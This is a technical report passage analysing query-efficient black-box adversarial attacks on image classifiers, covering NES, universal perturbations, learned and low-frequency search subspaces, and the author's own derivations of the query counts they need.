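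The same formula follows from a linear classifier, and Godfrey and colleagues think the close match supports the view that adversarial examples come from locally linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces. Their success rate counts every misclassified image, including those the network got wrong before the attack. The ResNet-50 was about 73% accurate, so its curves start at an error of roughly 27%.

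Their ℓ∞ curves for ImageNet come from random sets of pixel values, so they don't describe what NES does. NES probes dense random directions, which involve every value at once, and then moves every value by the sign of its estimate. Each entry of the estimate consists of a little of the true derivative and a lot of noise, so its sign is right only slightly more often than chance. With n slopes the resulting rise in the loss is about

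ε · √(2n/π) · ‖g‖₂

as long as n is small compared with d and no single derivative is much larger than the rest. If the derivatives follow a roughly Gaussian distribution over the image, this is the fraction √(n/d) of the largest possible rise, and n ≈ d(r/ε)² holds again with both distances in ℓ∞ (own derivation). A distance ratio of 0.1 then takes about 1,505 slopes, a tenth of what the attacker needs when changing only some of the values. Spreading the change widely makes use of every value's allowance, even though many values move the wrong way.

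This result would change if the gradient were concentrated in a single pixel. Franceschi and colleagues point out that the ℓ∞ problem would then have only one dimension. Random noise of size r∞ would do as well as the best perturbation whenever it changed that pixel in the right direction. *Prior Convictions* looked for sparse structure in the gradients of Inception v3 and found that they are not concentrated in this way.

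### How many signs have to be right

Ilyas and colleagues tested how inaccurate a gradient can be and still fool a classifier. They calculated the true gradient for 1,000 random ImageNet images, kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the values, and set the other signs at random. Then they took a single FGSM step with ε = 0.05. The network misclassified more than 60% of the resulting images.

About half of the random signs were correct by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. On a linear loss, the random signs contribute almost nothing because their effects cancel, and the non-random signs give 20% of the rise from a perfect FGSM step. If the loss were linear, the images that crossed the boundary would have r of at most about 0.2ε, or 0.01 (own arithmetic). Some of the misclassified images may have been misclassified before the step, since the rate covers all 1,000 images.

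Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) repeated the experiment in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* and extended it to MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report that correctly setting the signs of the largest 30% of derivatives produces a misclassification rate of about 70% on all three datasets. This test is easier than it appears, because if the derivatives are roughly Gaussian, the largest 30% account for 58% of the total rise (own calculation). Selecting derivatives at random better represents an attacker who doesn't know which ones are large.

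Even the random version uses a more accurate gradient than NES has after a few thousand queries. Reaching 20% of the full rise takes 0.04d slopes, or about 21,500 queries for an Inception v3 input at two queries per slope (own arithmetic). The experiment shows that a very inaccurate gradient can be enough. For NES to succeed with 1,735 queries on a linear loss, an even less accurate gradient must be enough.

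### The distance ratio that NES implies

The estimate can also be solved for the distance ratio that would explain a given query count. In tests by Ilyas and colleagues, NES averaged 1,735 queries on Inception v3 under the ℓ∞ budget, or about 868 directions at two queries per direction. With d = 268,203, the implied ratio is √(868/268,203), or 0.057. At that alignment, only about 51.8% of the estimated gradient signs are correct (own calculation).

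| Network | Norm | Average queries | Implied r/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ℓ∞ | 1,735 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ | 1,397 | 0.068 |
| VGG16 | ℓ∞ | 764 | 0.050 |
| Inception v3 | ℓ2 | 2,938 | 0.074 |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2 | 2,193 | 0.085 |
| VGG16 | ℓ2 | 1,244 | 0.064 |

The ratios are this report's own calculations. Including failed attacks would make typical ratios somewhat higher. ResNet-50 and VGG16 have the same input dimension, but attacking ResNet-50 took almost twice as many queries. Under the estimate, that difference comes from r, although settings meant for Inception v3 may also have contributed.

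These ratios need checking against distances obtained another way. At ε = 0.05, the VGG16 figure corresponds to an r∞ of about 0.64 brightness steps, on the 255-step scale of an image file. For a rough lower limit, we can use an experiment on a similar network, VGG-19. Franceschi and colleagues reduced the number of brightness levels in 8,000 images and recorded how coarse each image could become before its label changed. Rounding to fewer levels acts like random noise, so their formula relates the coarseness an image tolerates to its minimal distance. Most images kept their label at eight levels (3 bits), which by that formula means an r∞ of at least about 0.1 brightness steps (own arithmetic). The noisy FGSM experiment suggests an upper limit of 2.55 steps for the images it fooled.

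The implied value of 0.64 lies between the two limits, but this is a weak test because the limits differ by a factor of 25. The query count depends on the square of the distance, so predictions within those limits can differ by a factor of more than 600. A distance ratio of about 0.06 is plausible and would account for the whole gap between NES and value-by-value estimation, but it is inferred from the same query counts it is meant to explain.

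But a close boundary can't explain the faster attacks. In Dashtbani and colleagues' runs on ResNet-50, NES averaged 1,406 queries and Square Attack 74 under the same budget. Under the linear estimate, the distance ratio would be 0.068 for NES and 0.022 for Square Attack, even if each Square Attack query measures a new slope (own arithmetic). The minimal distance depends on the network and the image, not on the attack, so Square Attack must be choosing better directions than random ones.

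### Why the input dimension can cancel

The formula n ≈ d(r/ε)² still contains d, which seems to say that larger images are harder to attack. Whether they are depends on how the budget grows. If every value may change by ε∞, the whole change can have an ℓ2 length of ε∞√d. Substituting this for ε gives

n ≈ d · r₂² / (ε∞² d) = (r₂/ε∞)²

and d disappears. An attack that moves every value by a sign needs π/2 times as many slopes, because it discards the sizes of the estimated derivatives, but that factor doesn't depend on d either (own derivation). If r₂ is 1 and ε∞ is 0.05, the first formula gives 400 slopes for a small image of 32 × 32 pixels and the same 400 for a photograph of 299 × 299.

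The cancellation requires r₂ to stay constant as images grow. To support this, Dohmatob and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that the margin is of order 1, while an image typically has an ℓ2 length of order √d. Researchers have proved this for networks with random initial weights and observed it in trained ones.

But r₂ doesn't have to stay constant. Suppose we double the width and height of a network's input, which quadruples d, and have the network first average each block of 2 × 2 pixels. Each new pixel has a quarter of the old derivative. The sum of the absolute derivatives is unchanged, so r∞ is too. The ℓ2 length of the gradient halves, which doubles r₂, and the number of slopes quadruples along with d (own derivation). An attacker who knew about the averaging could undo the increase by moving the four pixels of each block together. That subspace has k = d/4 and contains the whole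 gradient, so (k/s)(r/ε)² gives the original count.

### Where the estimate fails

When r is close to ε, the attacker needs an accurate gradient estimate. A distance ratio of 0.9 requires 121,928 slopes on a 224 × 224 photograph, and above 1 no attack can succeed. NES also needs noticeably more slopes than least squares here, because its random directions are no longer nearly perpendicular once there are enough of them. Its alignment is about √(n/(n + d)), so it needs d/3 slopes to reach an alignment of 0.5, where least squares needs d/4, and more than 4d to reach 0.9 (own derivation). The distance ratio moves closer to 1 in targeted attacks and in attacks on networks trained to push the boundary away.

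Curvature is a more serious problem for ordinary networks, and the NES results on Inception v3 show signs of it. If those runs used the typical ℓ2 budget of 4.0, a linear loss predicts that the ℓ∞ attack, with a budget of 0.05, should need about 27 times fewer queries than the ℓ2 attack, because its budget allows a much longer change. The measured averages differ by a factor of only 1.7 (own arithmetic). As a result, the ℓ2 count implies an r₂ of about 0.3 and the ℓ∞ count about 1.2, although both figures describe the same distance. The ℓ∞ attack also solved more images, including harder ones, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. An ℓ∞ change can have an ℓ2 length of 25.9, and the gradient at the starting image may be a poor guide over that distance.

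Taking several steps appears to make up for some of this. With 10,000 queries on Inception v3, NES can measure 5,000 slopes, enough for an alignment of 0.137. It fooled 77.8% of images within that limit. The noisy FGSM step had an equivalent alignment of 0.2 and fooled "more than 60%". Unless the true figure was well above 60%, many short steps with a worse gradient did better than one long step with a better one. Under the linear estimate, the two kinds of attack are equivalent, so it can't account for this result. An attack that remeasures the slopes as it moves can adjust to the loss's curvature.

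The valid range of pixel values also limits the attacker. A pure white pixel can't become brighter and a pure black one can't become darker, so about half the changes the attacker wants to make to these pixels are impossible. If a fifth of the values in an image were at one end of the range, the loss would rise by a tenth less and the attack would need about 23% more slopes (own arithmetic). The effect is small for most photographs but larger for images with big black or white areas.

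Such images also show that the captured share can differ from k/d even when nobody has chosen the subspace with the gradient in mind. Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet images. Their theory predicted that VGG-19 would tolerate noise between ½√d and 2√d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation. Most images roughly fit this prediction, but VGG-19 tolerated more noise on those with many white pixels, which means those pixels held less than a k/d share of the gradient. Franceschi and colleagues suggest this happens because white pixels often belong to the background, so their positions are related to what the classifier responds to.

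## Whether input gradients share a few directions

A subspace saves queries only if it captures more of the gradient than a random subspace of the same size. Researchers often describe adversarial perturbations as "low-dimensional", which suggests that such subspaces exist, but the term can mean four different things:

- A single gradient is sparse, so that a few components hold most of its length in some fixed basis, such as individual pixel values.
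- The gradients of many images lie mostly in one small subspace.
- Around a single image, many mutually perpendicular directions lead across the decision boundary.
- Some subspace with far fewer than d dimensions contains adversarial examples for most images.

Sharing directions is different from being sparse. A linear classifier with weights of similar size has the same gradient at every image, but that gradient involves every pixel. A classifier that reacted to a different single pixel in each image would have sparse gradients with no shared directions. Either classifier could have many or few adversarial directions, depending on how close the decision boundary is.

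A small subspace can contain adversarial examples even if the gradient has no structure, because a random subspace is enough when the decision boundary is close to the image. But Godfrey and colleagues point out that most attacks that search a subspace choose it more carefully than at random.

### Testing gradients for sparsity

If the gradient were sparse, an attacker could find it with few queries. Compressed sensing methods can recover a d-dimensional signal with m non-zero components from on the order of m·log(d/m) measurements. For an Inception v3 gradient with 100 non-zero components, this is about 800 measurements before constant factors (own arithmetic). The attacker would need to know the basis in which the gradient was sparse, but not which components were non-zero.

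Ilyas and colleagues tested 5,000 gradients for sparsity by measuring how much of each gradient's length its largest k components held. They found no sparsity in pixel values or wavelets. They also tried a basis built by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The gradients weren't significantly sparse in that basis either, though they add that the gradients might be sparse in some other basis.

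Even a gradient with no structure looks uneven in such a test. If its components follow a Gaussian distribution, the largest 1% account for 8% of the squared length and the largest 10% account for 44% (own calculation). Compressed sensing would be useful only if gradients exceeded these figures by a wide margin.

### The gradient covariance

PCA takes its basis from data, so this test also bears on whether different gradients share directions. The gradient covariance measures that sharing. Divide each image's gradient by its length to get a unit vector η, form the d × d matrix ηηᵀ, and average over images:

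Σ = average of ηηᵀ

The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the average squared cosine between its direction and the gradients. The eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … add up to 1. The sum of the k largest,

s_k = λ₁ + … + λ_k

is the average captured share of the subspace that the first k eigenvectors span, and no other k-dimensional subspace has a higher average. If gradients pointed equally in all directions, every eigenvalue would be 1/d and s_k would be k/d, as for a random subspace. If they all pointed the same way, λ₁ would be 1.

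An average can hide images whose gradients lie almost entirely outside the subspace. A theorem by Dohmatob and colleagues limits how many there can be. For any α below √s_k,

fraction of images with alignment of at least α ≥ (s_k − α²) / (1 − α²)

where the alignment is the length of η's projection onto the subspace. The proof relies on the fact that no image can have a captured share above 1. If a fraction q of images reach alignment α, the average share is at most q + (1 − q)α², and solving for q gives the bound. With s_k = 0.25 and α = 0.1, it guarantees the alignment on only 24% of images (own arithmetic). The guarantee can't be much stronger, because s_k would also be 0.25 if a quarter of the gradients lay wholly inside the subspace and the rest wholly outside.

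Searching this subspace takes about (k/s_k)(r/ε)² slopes by the linear estimate. The ratio k/s_k is one divided by the average of the k largest eigenvalues, so it rises as the attacker adds weaker directions. In the earlier example, 1,000 dimensions that held a quarter of the squared length required 40 slopes. If the best 100 of them held a tenth of the squared length, searching only those 100 would take 10 slopes (own arithmetic). However, the larger subspace works on more images, because more gradients are aligned closely enough with it.

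Dohmatob and colleagues used 1,000 gradients per network to estimate Σ for the small networks on which they had tested random subspaces. In every network, Σ had one eigenvalue much larger than the rest. When they added the corresponding eigenvector to every test input, the fooling rate rose quickly with the budget and stayed above their theoretical lower bound.

These networks are a poor guide to ImageNet classifiers. In a network with one hidden layer, every gradient is a weighted sum of the weight vectors of the active hidden units. The two-layer networks in these experiments had 100 hidden units, so all their gradients lie in a subspace of at most 100 dimensions within the 784-dimensional input space. If the weights are random, two unrelated inputs share about half their active units, so their gradients have a cosine of about 0.5 before training (own derivation). The average also covered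 only inputs that the classifier assigned to one of its two classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a change that lowers a classifier's confidence in an image of a dog may not lower its confidence in an image of a bridge.

The theorem and the experiments also differ in the matrix they use. The proof uses Σ as defined above, but the experiments are described as subtracting the average gradient direction first. For a linear classifier, whose gradients are identical, this leaves a matrix of zeros (own observation). Eigenvalues calculated this way can therefore understate how much the gradients have in common.

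### One perturbation for many images

At ImageNet scale, the main evidence for shared directions comes from universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built them from 10,000 training images, letting each pixel value change by at most 10 of the 255 brightness steps (an ℓ∞ budget of 0.039). They went through the images one at a time. Whenever the perturbation so far failed to change an image's label, they added the smallest change that would do so and projected the total back to within the budget. They then counted how many of the 50,000 validation images changed label, and tested whether perturbations built for one network worked on others.

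| Network | Fooled by its own universal perturbation | Fooled by the one built for VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |

An attacker with a copy of VGG-19 could therefore change the label of more than half of the images on any of the other networks, using one query per image to check the result.

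Each network has many universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained five for GoogLeNet by reordering the training images, and no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1. They also trained VGG-F further on images with universal perturbations added, but a newly built perturbation still fooled it on 76.2% of images. Most perturbed images received one of a few dominant labels, so a universal perturbation may work mainly by raising the scores of particular classes.

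Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also looked for a common subspace by calculating the singular values of a matrix of perturbations for individual images. The square of a singular value measures how much of the perturbations' total squared length lies along one direction, and the values fell quickly. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) summarizes their conclusion that a low-dimensional subspace contains, for most images, a vector roughly perpendicular to the decision boundary. Dohmatob and colleagues call the spectrum long-tailed, meaning that a few directions stand out but many weak ones remain.

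*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) tested such subspaces by drawing random vectors from the span of the first five singular vectors. These vectors fooled the network on 36% of images on average in one case, where the singular values fell quickly, but on only 1.7% in another, where the values fell more slowly.

Khrulkov and Oseledets used singular vectors differently in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017). They took the matrix J of derivatives of a hidden layer's values with respect to the input, and searched for the perturbation v of a given size that makes Jv as large as possible across a batch of images. Using only 64 images, they built perturbations that fooled networks on more than 60% of 50,000 images. Dohmatob and colleagues describe the method as using the top eigenvector of the gradient covariance, but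 it measures the sensitivity of a hidden layer, not of the loss. The method would yield that eigenvector if the loss replaced the hidden layer, v and Jv were both measured in the Euclidean norm, and all gradients had the same length (own observation).

### Universal perturbations without shared gradients

A universal perturbation can exist even if the gradients have no direction in common. Suppose one class occupies a ball in d dimensions, with its images spread evenly throughout. Dohmatob and colleagues show that shifting every image by ε times the radius, in any single direction, moves at least a fraction

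1 − exp(−dε²/8)

of them outside the ball. With d = 150,528 and a shift of 2% of the radius, this is more than 99.9% (own arithmetic). But the gradient at each image points straight towards or away from the centre, so the gradients as a group point equally in all directions. Every eigenvalue of Σ is 1/d (own observation).

The shift works because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface and that surface curves around the images. If the boundary were flat, a shift in a random direction would move every image the same distance towards or away from it, and half of all directions would lead away.

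The decision boundaries of trained networks also curve in this way. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) examined cross-sections of the boundaries of CaffeNet and a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10. The boundary curved strongly around the image in the direction of universal perturbations, although the algorithm that built them wasn't designed to look for curvature. The paper argues that many images share a small subspace of such directions and that universal perturbations are like random vectors drawn from it. The images may therefore share the directions in which their boundaries curve rather than their gradients, and the fooling rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

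### A steep spectrum can hold little of the gradient

Singular values can fall rapidly even if the leading directions hold little of the gradient, so a rapid fall doesn't necessarily contradict the PCA test by Ilyas and colleagues, which found no strong concentration. Suppose one direction holds 1% of the squared length of Inception v3 gradients and the other 268,202 directions share the rest equally. The largest eigenvalue is then about 2,700 times any other, but an attacker confined to that direction misses 99% of the squared length (own arithmetic).

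A universal perturbation can work even if its direction holds less than 1% of each gradient's squared length. On a linear loss, its alignment with the gradient only has to reach the distance ratio, which is about 0.06 for Inception v3 under the ℓ∞ budget, as estimated from NES's query counts. For an ℓ2 attack with the same ratio, the direction would need to hold only 0.36% of each gradient's squared length, provided the attacker tries both the direction and its opposite (own arithmetic).

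Sampling can also make gradients look more concentrated in a few directions than they are. A thousand gradients always fit in a 1,000-dimensional subspace, even if they point in random directions. For random Inception v3 gradients, that subspace would capture only about 0.4% of a new gradient's squared length (own arithmetic). The captured share is therefore informative only if it is measured on images that weren't used to build the subspace. Ilyas and colleagues don't specify which vectors they used to build their PCA basis. If they used the same 5,000 gradients they tested, those gradients would have looked more concentrated than they are, which would strengthen the negative result.

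These measurements all come from fully connected and convolutional networks, with no vision transformers, so they don't show how concentrated the gradients of current architectures are.

### Many adversarial directions around one image

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted the mutually perpendicular directions that cause the same image to be misclassified. They proved that at most 1/α² such directions can each have a cosine of α or more with a given gradient, because the squared cosines add up to at most 1. A set of k perpendicular directions reaches this limit when each has a cosine of 1/√k with the gradient.

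On a linear loss, a direction is adversarial if its alignment is at least r/ε. The largest number of perpendicular adversarial directions is therefore

N ≈ (ε/r)²

and the estimate for a random search, n ≈ d(r/ε)², becomes n ≈ d/N (own derivation). A distance ratio of 0.1 gives 100 adversarial directions and a search that takes a hundredth of d slopes. Having many adversarial directions does make random search easier, but on a linear loss it is only another way of describing a close boundary.

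Tramèr and colleagues worked with MNIST and an ℓ2 budget of 5, enough to change each of the 784 pixels by 0.18. For a fully connected network, they found an average of 44.28 adversarial directions per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. An average of 24.87 of these directions also fooled a second, deeper network. The averages were lower for a pair of convolutional networks, with 15.18 directions for the first, of which 2.24 also fooled the second.

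The linear formula fits these counts only loosely. For a similar fully connected network, images were on average 1.64 from the decision boundary, for which the formula gives about nine directions by this report's calculation. Some of the difference comes from averaging, since an image very close to the boundary can add hundreds of directions to the total. Curvature may also contribute. Random perturbations from the span of the adversarial directions fooled the first network in 99% of cases. If the loss were linear and these samples covered the span evenly, half of them would have lowered the loss.

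### Why NES gains nothing from shared gradients

Shared directions help only an attacker who knows something about them. NES chooses its probe directions uniformly at random, so each slope it measures depends only on the gradient's length and its angle to a random vector. After n slopes, the expected alignment between the estimated and true gradients is about √(n/d), whether or not different images' gradients share directions (own derivation). Shared directions therefore can't explain why NES succeeds within a few thousand queries. They may explain the lower query counts of attacks that choose their probes differently.

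An attacker could learn the shared directions from earlier attacks on the same network. Suppose every gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with one common direction, and the attacker averages NES estimates for 1,000 photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, each based on 1,000 slopes. The average has a cosine of about 0.79 with the common direction, and so about 0.39 with the gradient at a new image (own calculation). That is far more than a single NES attack normally achieves. But the 1,000 estimates take two million queries, so this is only worthwhile for someone with a great many images to attack.

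### Borrowing gradients from other networks

Attackers can also get this knowledge without querying the target, by using a substitute network that does a similar task and whose weights they have. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) measured the cosine between the gradients of substitute and target models that distinguished handwritten eights from nines. When the cosine was higher, the best perturbations against the two models were more similar. Whether an attack transfers also depends on the size of the target's gradients. By the linear estimate, a substitute gradient with a cosine of only 0.1 is as useful as 1,505 slopes on a 224 × 224 photograph (own arithmetic).

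Tramèr and colleagues found that different models also have decision boundaries in nearly the same places. Along adversarial directions, the average gap between the boundaries of two undefended MNIST networks was 0.32, compared with a distance of 1.64 from the image to the first network's boundary. The gap grew to 0.63 when the second network was adversarially trained, but that was still small enough for a perturbation of length 5 to cross both boundaries. Such similarity isn't guaranteed, since Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

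Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, extracted a whole subspace from substitute networks. For each of 280,000 ImageNet images, they averaged the gradients of five networks, then used PCA to find the 9,408 main directions, a sixteenth of the 150,528 dimensions. They attacked a ResNet-18 with probes drawn only from that subspace. The attack was targeted and used only the model's top label, so its query counts can't be compared with those of score-based attacks, but its results still show that the subspace was useful.

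With 10,000 queries, the attack kept distortion within a moderate limit for 74% of 50 image pairs, compared with 50% for a similar attack that probed the full space. It succeeded for 74% and 76% of pairs when it instead used two fixed subspaces of the same size, built from smooth patterns without gradients. Li and colleagues suggest that 280,000 gradients may have been too few for PCA to find the best directions. Even if the gradients were spread evenly over all directions, the largest eigenvalue in a sample of this size would be about three times the average (own calculation), so weak shared directions would be hard to distinguish from chance.

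Li and colleagues report that a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions (k = d/16) can contain a component half as long as the gradient, which makes the captured share s 0.25. The ratio k/s is then 37,632, a quarter of d, so the attacker needs a quarter as many slopes (own arithmetic). They report that alignment rises about threefold, from 0.02 to 0.06, but their formula gives only a doubling (own arithmetic).

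### Learning a search space from unlabelled images

An attacker without a substitute network can use ordinary pictures instead. In *AutoZOOM*, Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them. Training it requires no labels or queries. The attacker then searches over codes, using only the decoder half of the network to turn each code into a full-size perturbation. All the attacks in the paper's experiments were targeted.

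On MNIST and CIFAR-10, searching over codes used roughly 35–40% fewer queries than the same attack on full-size images. On ImageNet, it used at least 95% fewer, and the full-size attack did not succeed within the limit of 200,000 queries. These savings come from the smaller search space alone. The paper also reports at least 93% fewer queries than ZOO, but the version of ZOO in these tests also searched a reduced space. Most of that reduction came from probing random directions instead of one coordinate at a time.

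If we treat the decoder as approximately linear, we can use the linear estimate to infer what share of the gradient the codes could reach. The ImageNet codes had 1.15% of the original dimensions, so using at most 5% as many queries implies a share of at least 0.23, twenty times that of a random subspace of the same size. The implied share is about 0.4 on MNIST, where the codes had 25% of the dimensions, and about 0.1 on CIFAR-10, where they had 6.25% (own arithmetic).

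Most of the benefit on ImageNet did not depend on a learned decoder. Tu and colleagues also replaced the decoder with bilinear resizing, the standard way to enlarge a small picture smoothly. The table shows each version's average number of queries before the first success, at the setting where that version used the fewest.

| Dataset | Resizing | Autoencoder | Saving from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
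| MNIST | 612 | 510 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 624 | 259 | 58% |
| ImageNet | 14,229 | 13,525 | 5% |

(The savings are own arithmetic.)

The autoencoder's advantage is even less clear when both versions must meet the same limit on distortion. On ImageNet, the two versions used 15,064 and 14,915 queries, a difference of 1%. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, at the settings in the table, the autoencoder needed more queries than resizing.

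Query counts leave out the resources needed to acquire this knowledge. Computing the universal perturbations required a network's weights and 10,000 images. Li and colleagues calculated 1.4 million gradients, and storing the averages at four bytes per value would take about 169 gigabytes (own arithmetic). AutoZOOM's decoder needed a collection of images and training. For an attacker with many images, these requirements may be small compared with the queries saved. Bilinear resizing needs no data or training. It assumes only that neighbouring pixels should change together, and on ImageNet it worked almost as well as the autoencoder.

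## Searching among low-frequency perturbations

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression uses, lets an attacker control the smoothness of a perturbation more precisely than bilinear resizing does. It splits an image into wave patterns, from those that change gradually across the whole picture to those that alternate from pixel to pixel. The attacker searches only among combinations of the gradual patterns.

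### The transform and its low-frequency corner

For one colour of an image with N × N pixels, the transform calculates N × N coefficients from the pixel values X:

V(a, b) = c_a c_b Σᵢ Σⱼ X(i, j) · cos[π(i + ½)a/N] · cos[π(j + ½)b/N]

The sums run over i and j from 0 to N − 1, c₀ is √(1/N), and every other c is √(2/N). Each coefficient measures how much of one pattern the image contains. The pattern for V(0, 0) is uniform brightness, and the pattern for V(*a*, *b*) has *a* half-waves down the image and *b* half-waves across it. The inverse transform multiplies each pattern by its coefficient and adds the results, which restores the image exactly.

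The transform preserves lengths and angles, so the captured share s of any group of patterns is the sum of the gradient's squared coefficients for those patterns, divided by the same sum over all patterns.

Suppose the derivatives along a row of four pixels are (2, 1, −1, −2). The two lowest-frequency patterns account for 99.5% of the squared length of this vector, whereas a random two-dimensional subspace would account for 50% on average. If the order is (2, −2, 1, −1) instead, the same two patterns account for only 13.2% (own calculation). Searching the low-frequency patterns would therefore help in the first case and hurt in the second.

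The low-frequency subspace contains the patterns for which a and b are both below N/f, where f is the reduction factor per side, so it has k = d/f² dimensions. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and f = 4 leaves 56 × 56 coefficients in each of three colours, or 9,408. By the linear estimate, a search in this subspace takes (k/s)(r/ε)² slopes, where s is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the subspace. This is f²s times fewer than in the full space. With f = 4, the search takes as many slopes as in the full space if s is 1/16, and 16 times fewer if s is 1.

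### One step of the attack

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, added this restriction to NES. With f = 4 and an ℓ∞ budget, one step goes as follows:

1. For each colour, draw 56 × 56 random Gaussian numbers, write them into the low-frequency corner of a table of 224 × 224 coefficients, and set the rest of the table to zero.
2. Apply the inverse transform to the three tables. The result u is a full-size pattern of soft blotches.
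3. Measure the slopes along, for example, 50 such patterns, combine them into the estimate ĝ and take a signed PGD step, all as in ordinary NES.

Over many draws, ĝ averages to the low-frequency part of the gradient. With the share of 0.25 that Li and colleagues report, 50 slopes give an alignment of 0.036, versus 0.018 in the full space (own arithmetic). Under an ℓ∞ budget, taking signs turns the soft blotches into flat patches with sharp edges, so the final change isn't purely low-frequency (own observation).

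### How much the low frequencies hold

Before running any query-based attacks, Guo and colleagues tested how often random noise changed a ResNet-50's predictions on 1,000 ImageNet images. Low-frequency noise changed the prediction more often than full-space noise of the same length, and f = 8 worked best. On a linear loss, noise from a subspace has an alignment of about √(s/k) with the gradient, so the low frequencies appear to hold more of the gradient than a random subspace of the same size would. But the noise had an ℓ2 length of up to 20, five times a typical budget, and the loss may be far from linear over that distance.

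They also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, a white-box method that uses gradient descent to look for the smallest adversarial change. They confined the search to the low-frequency subspace by dropping the high-frequency coefficients of every gradient.

| Reduction factor f | Dimensions | Success | Mean squared change per value | Relative length | Implied s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full space) | 150,528 | 100% | 0.0000278 | 1 | 1 |
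| 8 | 2,352 | 100% | 0.0000694 | 1.58 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 | 2.41 | 0.17 |
| 32 | 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 | 2.37 | not comparable |

(The last two columns are own arithmetic.)

On a linear loss, the shortest adversarial change inside the subspace has length r/√s, so the ratio of that length to r gives s. With f = 8, the attack fooled the network on every image with changes 1.58 times as long as in the full space. In a random subspace with the same 2,352 dimensions, the changes would have been about eight times as long as in the full space.

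The averages for f = 16 and f = 32 must cover different images. Any change available with f = 32 is also available with f = 16, so the smaller subspace at f = 32 could not allow shorter changes for the same images. The average at f = 32 probably leaves out the 44% of images on which the attack failed.

The implied shares may be too high. The full-space changes have a root-mean-square length of 2.05, about six times the boundary distance implied by NES's query counts for ResNet-50 (own arithmetic). A few images with distant boundaries could have raised this average, or the attack may have overshot the boundary. If it overshot more in the full space than in the subspace, low frequencies would look more effective than they are.

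### Queries saved

A share of 0.40 at f = 8 would cut the number of slopes about 26-fold (own arithmetic). The measured savings are much smaller. Guo and colleagues ran targeted NES attacks on a ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and up to 100,000 queries per image. Restricting the probes to f = 2 reduced the median number of queries from 22,389 to 12,444 and raised the success rate from 94.7% to 98.6%.

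With f = 2 the subspace has a quarter of the dimensions, so searching it would reduce the number of queries only fourfold even if the gradient lay wholly inside it. The measured reduction, a factor of 1.8, implies that the share s of the gradient inside the subspace was 0.45. But Guo and colleagues found that the attack was not very sensitive to f. If s were still 0.40 at f = 8, moving from f = 2 to f = 8 should have reduced the queries by a further factor of 14 (own arithmetic).

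Low-frequency NES compares well with AutoZOOM's learned decoder after accounting for the size of the changes to the image. AutoZOOM averaged 13,525 queries and low-frequency NES 17,558. But AutoZOOM's changes had an average ℓ2 length of 26.74, compared with 6.92 for low-frequency NES. On a linear loss, allowing changes that much longer would cut the number of slopes needed about 15-fold (own arithmetic).

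Guo and colleagues report the largest saving for the boundary attack, which uses only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping it misclassified. With low-frequency steps, the median number of queries fell from 4,020 to 1,128. But the original version used two queries per iteration, and the low-frequency version used one because it kept the size of its random steps fixed. The number of iterations fell by a factor of about 1.8, the same saving as for NES (own arithmetic). The fixed step size may have worked well only because the steps were low-frequency, so this correction could be too large.

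### Low, middle, high and random bands

These experiments always reduced the number of dimensions and removed the high frequencies at the same time. To separate the two effects, *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) compared four equally large sets of DCT patterns: the lowest frequencies, the highest, a middle band and a random selection. The images were 299 × 299 pixels, and the sets had 256², 128², 64² or 32² patterns per colour. A set of 128² patterns, for example, keeps 18.3% of the dimensions.

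The attacks used the momentum iterative method, a variant of PGD that averages gradients over successive steps, on 1,000 images. The ℓ∞ budget was 16/255 for untargeted attacks and 32/255 for targeted ones. Low-frequency perturbations always beat those from the other three sets of frequencies. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and then enlarging it, gave results similar to those for the low band.

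If a smaller search space were enough, all four sets should have done equally well. The linear estimate implies the same for black-box attacks, since a set that captures no more than a random subspace saves no queries. Sharma and colleagues didn't count queries, because their attacker had the gradients or took them from another network. This makes the comparison cleaner, because an attacker with gradients gains nothing from having fewer unknowns, so differences in success reflect which directions each band contains.

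On NASNet, an undefended network, a white-box attack restricted to low frequencies did worse than an unrestricted one, because the restriction discards part of a gradient the attacker already has. The same restriction still saves queries in a black-box attack, where it leaves fewer unknowns to measure. Low-frequency perturbations also didn't improve the transfer of adversarial examples between undefended networks.

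Against one adversarially trained network, however, the attack restricted to low frequencies worked better than the unrestricted one, both in the single-step untargeted attack and in the ten-step targeted attack. No restriction can help a white-box attacker when the loss is linear, so this advantage must involve the loss's curvature (own observation). Sharma and colleagues found that the adversarially trained networks they tested were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones.

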